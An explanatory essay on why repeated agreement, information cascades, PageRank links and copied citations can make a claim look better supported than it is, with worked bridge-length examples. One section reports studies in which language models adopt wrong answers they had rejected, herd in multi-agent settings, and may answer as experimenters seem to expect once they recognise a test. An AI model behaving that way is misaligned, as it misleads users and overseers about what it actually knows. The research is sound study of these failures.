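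Dependence can also make agreement stronger evidence. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times in six but have complementary skills, so they never make the same mistake. Any answer they share is then certain to be right, whereas two independent students with the same record would agree on a wrong answer once in 36 questions. Barnett admits that such certainty is unrealistic but thinks milder cases almost certainly occur, though perhaps less often than ordinary dependence.

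Later work supports the view that the amount of dependence alone doesn't determine what agreement is worth. Finnur Dellsén argued in 2020 that agreement among experts is more reliable the more autonomously they decide. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, shows that Dellsén's proof assumes that autonomous and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim. Dependent groups agree more often overall, so this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false claims. If the two groups are instead equally likely to agree on a false claim, the conclusion reverses. In Wright's example, one expert explains to another why some alternative is impossible, and both reach a truth that neither would have reached alone. In the bridge case, if talking to A leads B to agree with 90% of A's true figures but still only 30% of the false ones, B's agreement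 has a weight of 3, more than an independent measurement would have.

Wright still values autonomy, because experts who think for themselves raise a wider range of criticisms of a claim. That is an empirical reason to expect a high weight, and it doesn't hold where the critics all think alike. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, warn that the weight becomes hard to calculate as soon as sources also talk to one another. They distinguish three reasons why reports may be correlated: shared evidence, shared background and direct communication, any of which may produce the same pattern of agreement. Bayesian networks, the usual diagrams for such calculations, can represent each of these among a few sources, but according to Pilditch and colleagues, they fail for even a small social network.

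### Rumours and silence

Coady extends the defence of repetition to rumours. In *Rumour Has It* (2006), Coady finds the usual case against believing rumours extremely weak. Coady's later book argues that people are less likely to pass on a rumour they find implausible, because they prefer not to look gullible. Each person who hears a rumour thus acts as a filter, so it normally becomes more credible as it spreads. Coady makes an exception for rumours that spread because they meet some psychological or social need.

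Alexandra objects that people judge plausibility by what they already believe. In a group with a shared prejudice, false rumours that fit the prejudice seem plausible and spread easily. Medieval Europeans who hated Jews passed on the story that Jews murdered Christian children, and its spread among them was no evidence for it. Such people filter heavily, but they let through the wrong claims, so their weight in the formula may be below 1.

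Filtering works in some places. Alexandra cites research since the 1940s, reviewed by DiFonzo and Bordia (2008), which found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and become more so as they circulate. Employees have a stake in knowing whether their office will close, some of them have relevant information, and they all know who has been wrong before. A travel site that publishes the length of a bridge has almost nothing at stake, and few of its readers will learn that the figure was wrong.

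When an editor repeats true claims more often than false ones, leaving a claim out is also evidence about it. The editor who repeats 90% of true claims and 45% of false ones leaves out 10% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones. A reader who knows that this editor saw the 412-metre figure and left it out should lower its probability from 0.70 to 0.30. But a search for the length of the bridge returns only pages that give a length, so the searcher never sees the editors who left the figure out.

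The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has examined a common argument from silence, "If that were true I would have heard about it by now". Its strength depends on the probability of hearing nothing if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing nothing if it is false. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that the city's main bridge closed last week. The resident would have a 95% chance of hearing about a real closure and a 1% chance of hearing a false report if the bridge had stayed open. Hearing nothing then cuts the probability of closure to about 0.6%. If the bridge were instead a footbridge in another country, the resident might have only a 2% chance of hearing about a closure, and hearing nothing would leave the probability almost unchanged at 10%.

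The absence of a report is evidence against a fact only if someone was in a position to discover the fact and willing to publish it, enough time has passed, and the news would normally reach the person doing the reasoning. These conditions are easy to overlook when the missing report is a correction. A lack of objections is a good reason to trust a widely copied figure only if people who know the right figure read the sites that print the wrong one, take the trouble to object, and publish where others will find the objection. In the bridge case, two pages gave a different length, but an agent whose search missed them might mistake their absence from its results for agreement.

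### Language models as repeaters

A language model that restates a web page can in principle be a discriminating repeater. Its training may have included surveys, engineering reports and other sources that the page's author never saw. Bara observes that a model may correct a text while paraphrasing it, and such corrections would give its repetition weight. Whether a model makes them depends partly on its instructions. Someone who asks for a faithful summary wants the page's claims reproduced, errors included, and a model that complies perfectly has a weight of 1 whatever its training included.

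Even when the task is to answer correctly, a model may not use what it knows. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, covering arithmetic, logic and several sciences. They measured how often each model could solve a problem unaided, how often it correctly judged a proposed answer when asked to check it, and how often it adopted correct and incorrect answers supplied by a tool, a document or a user. The weight of a model's agreement as evidence is its adoption rate for correct answers divided by its rate for incorrect ones.

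In logic problems where an answer had to satisfy a set of conditions, models adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. On some scientific problems the rate reached 99.4%. If a model adopts 93% of false proposals, its agreement has a weight of at most 1/0.93, or about 1.08, even if it adopts every true one. That would raise a probability of 0.70 to no more than 0.72. Kawada and Kellis found part of the reason inside the models. In Llama, they found a signal that indicated whether a proposed answer was valid, but altering it barely changed the model's answer. Altering the corresponding signal in Gemma did change the answer.

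These rates come from problems with checkable answers, and the effect varied with the model and the subject. A model's rejection of a proposal affected its final answer most where the proposal was easy to check, and in one model longer reasoning reduced the adoption of wrong proposals. So the experiments don't show that every model repeats whatever it reads. But they do show that we can't assume a model will leave a claim out of its own writing just because it says the claim is false when asked.

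Kawada and Kellis also found that models accept errors more readily when they were already inclined to make them. In their example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. A model that was already likely to answer 137 is more likely to accept the calculator's result. Popular errors on the web could have the same effect. A model trained on thirty copies of the travel site's 412 metres would more readily accept 412 from a page it retrieves later. Its agreement would look like independent evidence, but would come from the site that swapped the digits.

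A convincing test of whether a model is more likely to repeat a claim if it is true would start with pairs of pages that differ only in whether a particular claim is true. Testers would have the model restate each page under its usual instructions and count how often it asserts the claim itself, excluding sentences that only attribute the claim to the page. The false claims would have to include common misconceptions and the model's own typical mistakes, since a model that rejects absurd claims may still repeat plausible ones. Measuring overall accuracy wouldn't be enough, because a model that repeats everything in a source that is right 95% of the time is also right 95% of the time.

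The test needs a fair number of claims. If a model repeats 18 of 20 true claims and 9 of 20 false ones, the estimated weight is 2, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.3. With 200 of each and the same rates, it narrows to between 1.7 and 2.35. The result would apply only to claims of the kind tested, since a model that can distinguish true claims from false ones about famous bridges may be unable to do so for the bridge in question. A second run of the same model would need its own test, restricted to claims that the first run repeated. If the second run repeats all the false ones, its repetition adds no evidence, however well the first run filtered out false claims.

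## Information cascades

An information cascade is a sequence of choices in which people rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. For example, an editor with private evidence against a figure can reasonably print it if several earlier publications agree on it, because the evidence behind them may outweigh the editor's own. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch used the term in 1992, when they published a model in which everyone reasons this way. Each person in the model wants only to be right and handles probabilities perfectly, yet the group often settles on the wrong answer.

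### The model step by step

Suppose again that the bridge is either 412 or 421 metres long, with equal probability. People decide one after another, in a fixed order, which figure to publish. Each has made one private measurement, which gives the true figure with probability 0.7, and the measurements are independent given the truth. Everyone can see the figures earlier people published, but not their measurements. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

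*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of this research, calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has only her own measurement, so she publishes it, and Bob can tell what she measured. If his measurement agrees with hers, he publishes the same figure. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

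Suppose that Ann and Bob have both published 412. Ann's choice has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Bob's is weaker evidence, because he may have measured 421 and tossed a coin. He repeats 412 with probability 0.85 if it is right (0.7 plus half of 0.3) and 0.65 if it is wrong (0.3 plus half of 0.7). His choice therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31, and the odds for 412 are about 3.05 to 1. If Carol has measured 421, her measurement multiplies these odds by 3/7, reducing them to about 1.31 to 1. They still favor 412, so she should publish it whichever number she measured.

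Carol's choice no longer depends on what she measured, so it gives the fourth person no information. That person faces the same evidence Carol did and makes the same choice, as does everyone after them. The thousandth follower has a measurement and reasons correctly, but adds as little evidence as someone who copies blindly. If Ann and Bob publish different figures, their choices cancel out, and Carol is in the position Ann was in.

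Ann and Bob both publish the right figure with probability 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.595, and both publish the wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.195. They disagree with probability 0.21, in which case the process starts again with Carol. The cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. It usually starts quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten people is about 1 in 2,400.

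A crowd of any size is therefore right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% for one person alone. Three people who showed each other their measurements and took the majority would be right 78% of the time, and a thousand would almost never be wrong. The crowd's agreement is only as strong as evidence from about 1.3 independent reports, whatever its size or margin. If a cascade of this kind produced the thirty pages that give 412 and the two that give 421, the odds for 412 are about 3 to 1, whereas simple counting gave twenty billion to one.

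The order of the measurements can matter more than how many support each value. If the first two people measure 412 and the next thousand measure 421, everyone publishes 412.

For any accuracy *p*, the probability that the cascade is right is:

probability of a correct cascade = *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

When private evidence is weak, people gain almost nothing from watching one another. If each person's evidence is right 51% of the time, the cascade is right 51.3% of the time. Yet the probability that a cascade has started after two people is still about 75%.

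Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in 1992, in which people choose from a continuous range, such as all possible lengths for the bridge. Some people have no information. The others have a signal that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they can't tell which. People are rewarded only if their choice is exactly right. Suppose Ann publishes 412, Bob repeats it, and Carol's own signal is 415. Bob may have had no information and copied Ann. But he may also have had a signal of 412, and since two noisy signals would hardly ever match, 412 would then be right. Carol therefore publishes 412. She doesn't compromise on 413, because a near miss brings no reward and nobody's evidence supports that figure. The model thus explains why people might copy a precise figure exactly. In many other models with a continuous range of choices, each person would shift the figure slightly towards their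 own evidence and so reveal it.

### Other ways to reach agreement

People can agree for reasons that the 1992 cascade model doesn't cover. A site that republishes whatever it finds has no private evidence to ignore. Someone who feels pressure to conform may repeat the group's answer while still believing a different one. Professionals may follow their colleagues because being wrong alongside others harms a career less than being wrong alone. Economists call this reputational herding.

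In 1999 Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described availability cascades, which combine several of these causes. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Each public mention of a danger makes it easier to recall, so more people believe in it and mention it. Others doubt it but keep quiet, or join in, to protect their reputations.

Some researchers also use "cascade" for anything that spreads. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), it means the spread of a post among agents that see how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. The term applies there even if no agent ignores its own evidence.

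New evidence helps distinguish these cases. Suppose a thousand people have followed Ann and Bob, and a surveyor then publishes a measurement of 421 with the usual accuracy of 0.7. In an information cascade, the odds for 412 fall from 3.05 to 1.31, and the next person who has privately measured 421 will publish 421. Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades fragile for this reason. Followers know that the crowd's evidence is only slightly better than their own, however long the cascade has lasted. One more survey would not sway people who fear punishment for dissent, or change what an automatic copying site publishes.

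### What breaks a cascade

The surveyor's report works because everyone can see that it is a measurement and not another choice. If all the followers published their own measurements, the evidence would accumulate until the group was almost certain of the truth. Even the possibility that the facts have changed can make people return to their own evidence, since the early choosers' information may be out of date.

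New public information does not always help, though. If Ann's accuracy is 0.71 and everyone knows it, Bob should follow her even when his own measurement disagrees. Everyone then relies on Ann's single measurement, and the group is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. A slightly more accurate source can therefore make the group less accurate by going first. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from deferring to senior ones.

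Very strong private evidence can also prevent a wrong cascade from lasting. In the simple model every measurement is equally strong. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen (2000) let the strength vary, and proved that the group eventually learns the truth if and only if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong. Someone will then eventually have evidence strong enough to contradict any crowd. If no private measurement ever favours one figure by more than 3 to 1, nobody has reason to contradict a crowd whose choices give odds above 3 to 1. Even when private evidence has no limit, learning can be extremely slow. Nobody could tell from a finite record of choices whether very strong evidence is impossible or merely rare.

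Finer choices can also reveal more. Suppose people publish a probability that the bridge is 412 metres long, and are penalised by the square of its distance from the truth (1 if the bridge is that long, 0 if it isn't). If they may choose only 0, 0.5 or 1, someone whose measurement has an accuracy of 0.7 should publish 0.5 whatever they measured, so nobody learns anything from the published number. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that with five evenly spaced options, the typical error of the group's eventual answer falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. Similarly, readers would learn more from a website that printed a length and how certain it was than from one that printed only the length.

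People who ignore earlier reports also keep adding information. Suppose one person in ten always publishes their own measurement, and nobody knows who these people are. In a cascade for 412, the next person dissents with probability 0.03 if 412 is right and 0.07 if it is wrong. A dissent is therefore as strong evidence against 412 as a fresh report of 421. Each person who agrees raises the odds for 412 by about 4%, and seventeen in a row roughly double them. But the dissenters must use evidence. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) notes that random deviations do not make choices informative again, so it would not help if a tenth of people chose at random.

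### Followers who take every choice as fresh evidence

*Learning to Unlearn* contrasts a rational follower, who knows that most of the crowd was also following, with a naive one, who treats each earlier choice as an independent signal. In the bridge example, both would join the crowd after two matching choices, but they would differ in how sure they became.

| Choices of 412 in a row | Odds for a rational follower | Odds for a naive follower |
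|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.1 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 3.1 to 1 | 12.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.1 to 1 | 4,784 to 1 |

One contrary survey is enough to make a rational follower consult their own measurement again, but a naive follower who has seen ten choices would need nine such surveys. Cascades among naive people are therefore not fragile, and they become harder to correct the longer they last.

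Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin showed in 2010 that naive people can become confident of a falsehood even when everyone can express exactly what they believe, which would let rational people learn the truth. Suppose each person announces the logarithm of their odds, so that combining independent evidence means adding. Ann announces her own evidence, and Bob announces the sum of hers and his. Carol should add her evidence only to Bob's total, which already includes Ann's, but if she is naive she adds it to both announcements and counts Ann's evidence twice. The next naive person counts it four times, and the tenth person counts it 256 times. If Ann measured 412 and the nine people after her all measured 421, the tenth person would think the two figures equally likely.

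People can also hear the same evidence repeatedly through conversation. Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel (2003) modelled groups whose members keep updating on one another's opinions without accounting for repeated information. In their model, a person's influence on the final consensus depends on how accurate they are, how many people listen to them, and who listens to those people.

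Naive averaging sometimes reaches the truth. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson (2010) studied people who repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear. If everyone starts with an independent estimate, the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows, provided that the most influential person's influence shrinks towards zero.

A central website can prevent this. Imagine that it and 100 bloggers start with independent, equally accurate estimates of the bridge's length. Each day every blogger moves halfway towards the site's figure, and the site moves halfway towards the bloggers' average. Half of the final consensus comes from the site's original estimate, so the consensus is only about as accurate as the average of four independent estimates. Adding a million more bloggers would not raise that number above four. If everyone had given all the estimates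 equal weight, the consensus would have been as accurate as the average of all 101.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose at random between an urn with two balls marked "a" and one ball marked "b", and an urn with one "a" and two "b" balls. Participants took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and announce which urn they thought it came from. A draw matched the urn's majority letter with probability 2/3, and participants earned money for correct guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds (73%) in which the early guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

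Later experiments showed that people follow others less than they should. Georg Weizsäcker (2010) pooled data from 13 experiments and found that when participants would have earned more by following the others, they usually stuck to their own signal. The average participant abandoned it only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1.

This stubbornness costs the individual money, but it can help the group, because observers learn more from people's choices when those people rely on their own evidence. In the bridge example, a stubborn Bob would publish his own measurement instead of tossing a coin. Carol would then join a cascade only when two real measurements agreed, and the cascade would be right 84% of the time instead of 75%. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the same point about people who are overconfident in their own information.

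### Language-model agents in the queue

Researchers have recently given similar tasks to language models, with very different results. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with financial professionals. Eight traders acted in turn on an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each saw the price and the earlier trades. Before receiving a private signal that was correct 70% of the time, each also said how they would trade on either signal, so the experimenters could see directly whether the signal affected their decision.

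The four models that Hansen and Lee tested bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The models never traded the same way on both signals, while the professionals did so 12% of the time. The models mostly ignored the crowd rather than wisely resisting it. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the asset's expected value at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. The earlier trades implied values of 96 and 83, so it should have bought at the price of 62 either way. When Hansen and Lee prompted the models to make optimal decisions, the models traded the same way regardless of their signal 59% of the time, mostly when following the market was profitable, so a small change in instructions can determine whether models cascade.

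Unlike the bridge example, a trading game has a price that responds to earlier choices. In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the sequential task itself. Some models made the choices, and another acted as a planner that could pay to change the accuracy of their private signals. The planner's behaviour broadly matched the theory, but some deviations suggested reasoning that did not follow Bayes' rule. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that a sequence of agents that did follow Bayes' rule would end in a cascade.

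Models also seem to give other people's choices more weight when the evidence is weaker. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a private clue and the choices of one to three advisers, then estimated the weight they put on each. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule. When the clue and advisers were each right 70% of the time, the models gave the clue a weight of 0.85 and an adviser 0.71. At 55% accuracy, they gave the clue 0.81 and an adviser 1.55. That is a small overreaction, equivalent to treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as if they were right 58% of the time.

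The comparison is also flawed because the 70% task was about investment and the 55% task was about law, so the subject may explain part of the difference. The researchers described each adviser as having a fixed accuracy, which gave the models no reason to check whether one adviser had followed another. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models can recognise a cascade.

Models herd strongly in some matters of taste. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had 13 models recommend songs from a list of 48 after reading the lyrics. Some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, and others did not. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted by these counts, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. In an earlier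 version of the experiment with people, later choices in 15 of 16 groups moved back towards the songs that people liked independently. The models' later choices did not move consistently in either direction.

More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison with humans is rough because the people listened to songs and the models read words. The task had no true answer and no private signals, so it shows how popularity produces more popularity but not whether models would ignore evidence of a fact.

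The way a prompt presents other agents' opinions also affects how much models conform. *Herd Behavior* (2025) found that models conform more when the prompt lists the peers who disagree with them before those who agree. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) replaced summaries such as "k agents chose A" with a round-table discussion, from which the model had to infer the others' opinions. Herding then fell sharply and in some set-ups disappeared. Leading models had identified the original task as a psychology experiment, so they may have given the answers the experimenters seemed to expect.

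For the same reason, simulated crowds are a poor substitute for human ones. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) had models act out 30 classic social experiments. In one, people adopt a behaviour more readily in a clustered network, where they hear about it from several contacts, than in a random one. A simulated run had the opposite result, with 4 of 14 agents adopting the behaviour in the clustered network and 7 of 14 in the random one. In another experiment, twelve simulated readers voted in turn on a comment with a starting score of −1, 0 or +1. All twelve voted it up whatever the starting score. They hadn't followed one another, but anyone who saw only the final score would have thought the comment unusually popular.

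*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that passing on reasons made chains of large models more prone to cascades when they assessed applications, although in theory it should make them less prone. The later agents agreed with the first more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Persuasively written reasons seem to have made dissent less likely. Some of the agreement may have arisen because similar models that read the same application would often reach the same decision separately. In either case, the later agents' approval added almost no evidence.

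### Web pages as choices

Web publishing resembles the model in some respects. Authors publish one after another, can see what others have published, and often don't mention their doubts. But they rarely see every earlier page, and a search engine may show them only the most popular ones. They can give both figures, state a range or correct a page later. They may also care more about attracting visitors than about getting the bridge's length right.

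The biggest difference is that authors can give reasons on their pages. An author who writes "we measured the deck in March and got 421 metres" publishes private evidence as well as a choice, and later authors can add that evidence to their own. Such a page can break a cascade, but an explanation copied from an earlier page along with its figure can't, because it reveals nothing about what the second author knew.

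Many authors have also made no measurement of their own. A thousand travel sites that copy Ann's page are right only as often as she is, slightly less often than a crowd in a cascade. The difference matters more when someone tries to correct a mistake. After a cascade, they could almost certainly find the true length by asking the thousand followers what they measured, but the travel sites contain only Ann's figure.

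The model fits best where readers can see what an author chose but not the information behind the choice. This is often true of star ratings and lists of recommended products. It is also true of many links, which show the page an author picked but not what else the author had read.

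## How citations and links accumulate without checking

Search engines use links to rank pages, and universities use citations to help decide whom to promote. Both treat each link or citation as a vote for the page or paper it points to. But people can link to a page or cite a paper without checking it, and a popular page attracts more links simply because more people come across it.

### PageRank

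Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, described the ranking method PageRank in 1998. They adapted the idea from the practice of judging papers by their citations, but they did not count all links equally. Each page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to, so a link is worth most when it comes from a page with a high score and few other links. In a web of *N* pages:

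score of a page = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × *S*

Here *S* is the sum of the shares that a page receives from the pages linking to it, and *d* is usually 0.85. Brin and Page explained the formula by imagining someone who browses at random. At each step, this person follows a random link with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web. A page's score is the share of time the person spends on it in the long run.

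Suppose the web has only three pages. A city guide says that the bridge is 412 metres long and links to a blog, which copied the figure and links back to the guide. A surveyor who measured 421 metres links to the guide to point out its mistake, but nobody links to the surveyor. Since each page has only one link, it passes its whole score along that link:

surveyor = 0.05

blog = 0.05 + 0.85 × guide

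guide = 0.05 + 0.85 × (blog + surveyor)

The scores are 0.486 for the guide, 0.464 for the blog and 0.05 for the surveyor. The blog's link adds 0.394 to the guide's score, about nine times the 0.043 that the surveyor's link adds, because the guide links to the blog and nobody links to the surveyor. The guide and the blog, which both give the wrong figure, have 95% of the total score. The surveyor linked to the guide to object to it, and that link helped rank the guide first.

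PageRank assumes that people link to pages because they think the pages are good, and the surveyor's link breaks this assumption. Since 2005, authors have been able to label such links "nofollow" to ask search engines not to treat them as endorsements, but an author has to know about the label and use it. A harder problem is that people can link only to pages they have found, many of them through search engines. A page at the top of the results gains links that a better page lower down does not, and those links help keep it there. The theorems in *Linking as voting* that support link ranking assume that people choose their links independently, but they don't if they all choose from the same search results.

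### How a claim about a muscle disease became accepted

In science, readers can compare each citation with what the cited paper reports. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) did this for one claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. Greenberg searched the English-language medical literature up to October 2007 and found 242 papers that discussed the claim, with 675 citations among them.

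Only ten papers contained experimental data on whether the protein and its precursors are abnormally present in patients' muscles. They received 214 of the citations, or 32%. The rest went to reviews, experiments on animals or cell cultures, and other papers without such data.

Four of the ten papers supported the claim, and they received 94% of the 214 citations. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim and received 6%. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six came from the same laboratory as the four popular papers, so other researchers seem to have been avoiding the results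 rather than the people who produced them.

Greenberg calls this neglect citation bias and describes several other ways the claim gained support. One is amplification, in which authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it. If a review cites four experiments and fifty later papers cite the review, 200 citation chains lead back to those experiments, though no one has examined another patient. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive chains grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by one research group were part of 95% of all the chains.

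Some authors also turned a hypothesis into a fact by citing it. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations supporting this idea about timing, nine were to papers that did not address timing. Other authors cited a contrary result as if it were favourable. One study had found neither the protein nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few fibres containing them in the other two. Three papers cited it as confirmation, and within ten years their citations had become part of 7,848 chains of supportive citations.

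Greenberg also scored the papers with an algorithm related to PageRank that identifies the "authorities" in a network. The ten highest-scoring papers all supported the claim, and six of them had no data on it. Greenberg then simulated a literature in which every author who made the claim also acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. In that simulation, five of the six contrary papers became authorities. Their low scores in the real network therefore resulted from other authors' choices about what to cite and are not evidence about the quality of their experiments.

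The study covered one claim, so it can't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere, and Greenberg didn't test whether the claim was true. He suggests that the field may have been in an information cascade, but also notes that many authors may never have seen the contrary data, which no review mentioned. In that case they had no evidence of their own to ignore. The claim also influenced funding. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals that discussed it and found biased citation or invented support in eight.

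### Copied misprints

Greenberg had to read hundreds of papers to trace one claim. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, estimated how many citing authors had consulted a paper by studying only the mistakes in their references. Their main example was a famous physics paper from 1973 with 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, such as a wrong page number, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one of them appeared 78 times. People who mistype a four-digit page number separately will rarely produce the same wrong number, so nearly all the repeated misprints must be copies. (Shared mistakes can reveal copying between websites in the same way.)

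A first estimate is that 23% (45/196) of the people who misprinted the citation had consulted the paper, assuming that the 45 who introduced a misprint had and the 151 who repeated one had not. But people can also introduce new misprints while copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model in which each new author finds the paper in somebody else's reference list. The author consults the original with probability *R* and otherwise copies the reference, including any misprint in it. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability *M*.

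Let *t* be the share of citations that contain a misprint. A new citation contains one if its author makes a new mistake, or makes none but copies an old one. Once the share has settled down, it satisfies:

*t* = *M* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *M*)*t*

For this paper, *M* is 45/4,300, or about 1%, and *t* is 196/4,300, or about 4.6%. Solving for *R* gives 0.22. The first citation was probably correct, so misprints would have taken time to build up. Allowing for this reduces the estimate to 0.17. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that only about 20% of citing authors had read the original. By "read" they meant only having consulted the paper, or a trusted database, when writing the reference.

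One objection is that someone may read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from another list. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much work as typing it from the original, and that anyone who tried to find the paper from a misprinted reference would probably have noticed the mistake. Their later review, *Theory of citing* (2011), concedes that the model's *R* applies only to authors who found the paper through another reference list, and that others may have come across it directly. It also notes that the model doesn't account for authors who cite the paper several times and may repeat their own old misprint. The database that supplied the citations may also have introduced or corrected some errors.

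The 20% is therefore best treated as a rough estimate of how often people who find a reference in someone else's list go back to the original. No such estimate is possible when the copied reference is correct, because an author who learns about an experiment from a review but cites only the experiment looks the same as one who has read both. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes this practice as a way for unverified claims to spread.

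If the estimate is roughly right, a typical citation adds little evidence. Suppose one citing author in five opens the original, and those who do drop half of the false claims and none of the true ones. Citing authors overall then repeat all the true claims and 90% of the false ones, so each citation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1/0.9, or 1.11. Eight such citations would match one independent report with reliability 0.7, but only if the authors' checks were unrelated.

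Copying can also give equally good papers very different citation counts. Suppose two papers report the same finding equally well and have one citation each. Every later author picks an earlier citation at random and copies it. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn and have proved that the first paper's eventual share of the citations is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. So there is a 50% chance that one paper will end up with at least three times as many citations as the other through luck alone.

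### The Brazilian aardvark

Sometimes a page cites a source that copied the claim from that same page. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as "the Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up as a joke. By 2014, when the journalist Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker*, the name had appeared in several British newspapers, and the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article as its source. Randall reported that a Google search found no mention of the name from before the edit. The cartoonist Randall Munroe had named this process "citogenesis" in 2011.

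A reader who followed Wikipedia's footnote would have found a national newspaper that did use the name. To verify the name, the reader also needed to know where the newspaper had got it, and newspapers rarely give a source for an animal's nickname.

Unlike a false bridge length, this particular falsehood could eventually become true, because an animal's name is whatever people call it.

### Whether much-cited findings hold up

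If citing authors filtered out errors, findings with many citations should be true more often than findings with few. Replications, which repeat a study with new data, are one way to test this. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals that three large projects had tried to replicate. It counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

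The papers that failed this test averaged 153 more citations than the others by the end of 2019, or about 16 more per year. The gap did not close after the replications were published, and only 12% of the later citations that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked acknowledged the failure. Before the replications, experts bet on which findings would replicate, and their bets predicted the results well. The papers they doubted also had more citations. So researchers in these fields had information about which findings were weak, but the citation counts didn't reflect it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence for interesting results, though they did not test this explanation.

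The finding changed as people repeated it. According to UC San Diego's press release *A New Replication Crisis*, other researchers cite replicable papers "153 times less". In the Horizons magazine report *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations*, this became "over 150 times more often" for papers that failed to replicate. The 153 is a difference between two averages, not a ratio, as a 2024 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, points out.

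In the same post, Carol Ting objects to sorting papers into two groups according to whether one replication reached statistical significance. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a newer and larger project, compared thirteen ways of judging whether a replication had succeeded and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the method. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, add that some early projects used samples that were too small, so some true findings probably failed to replicate. But if there was nothing unusual about how these mislabelled papers were cited, the errors would tend to obscure a real citation gap between the groups rather than create a false one.

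How replicators chose the papers is a more serious concern. A reader of Gelman's blog suggested that they might choose both famous papers and papers with surprising results that seem likely to fail. Many failures would then be famous papers, even if fame and failure were unrelated in science as a whole. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say they used these three projects because each selected papers by objective criteria. But the papers came only from leading journals, which may not represent the rest of the literature.

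A broader set of studies does not confirm the gap. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, analysed 190 studies from 27 journals. Of these, 80 had replicated, and citation counts did not predict which ones. The data were about 13 times more probable if citations were unrelated to replication than under the alternative Dougherty and Horne tested.

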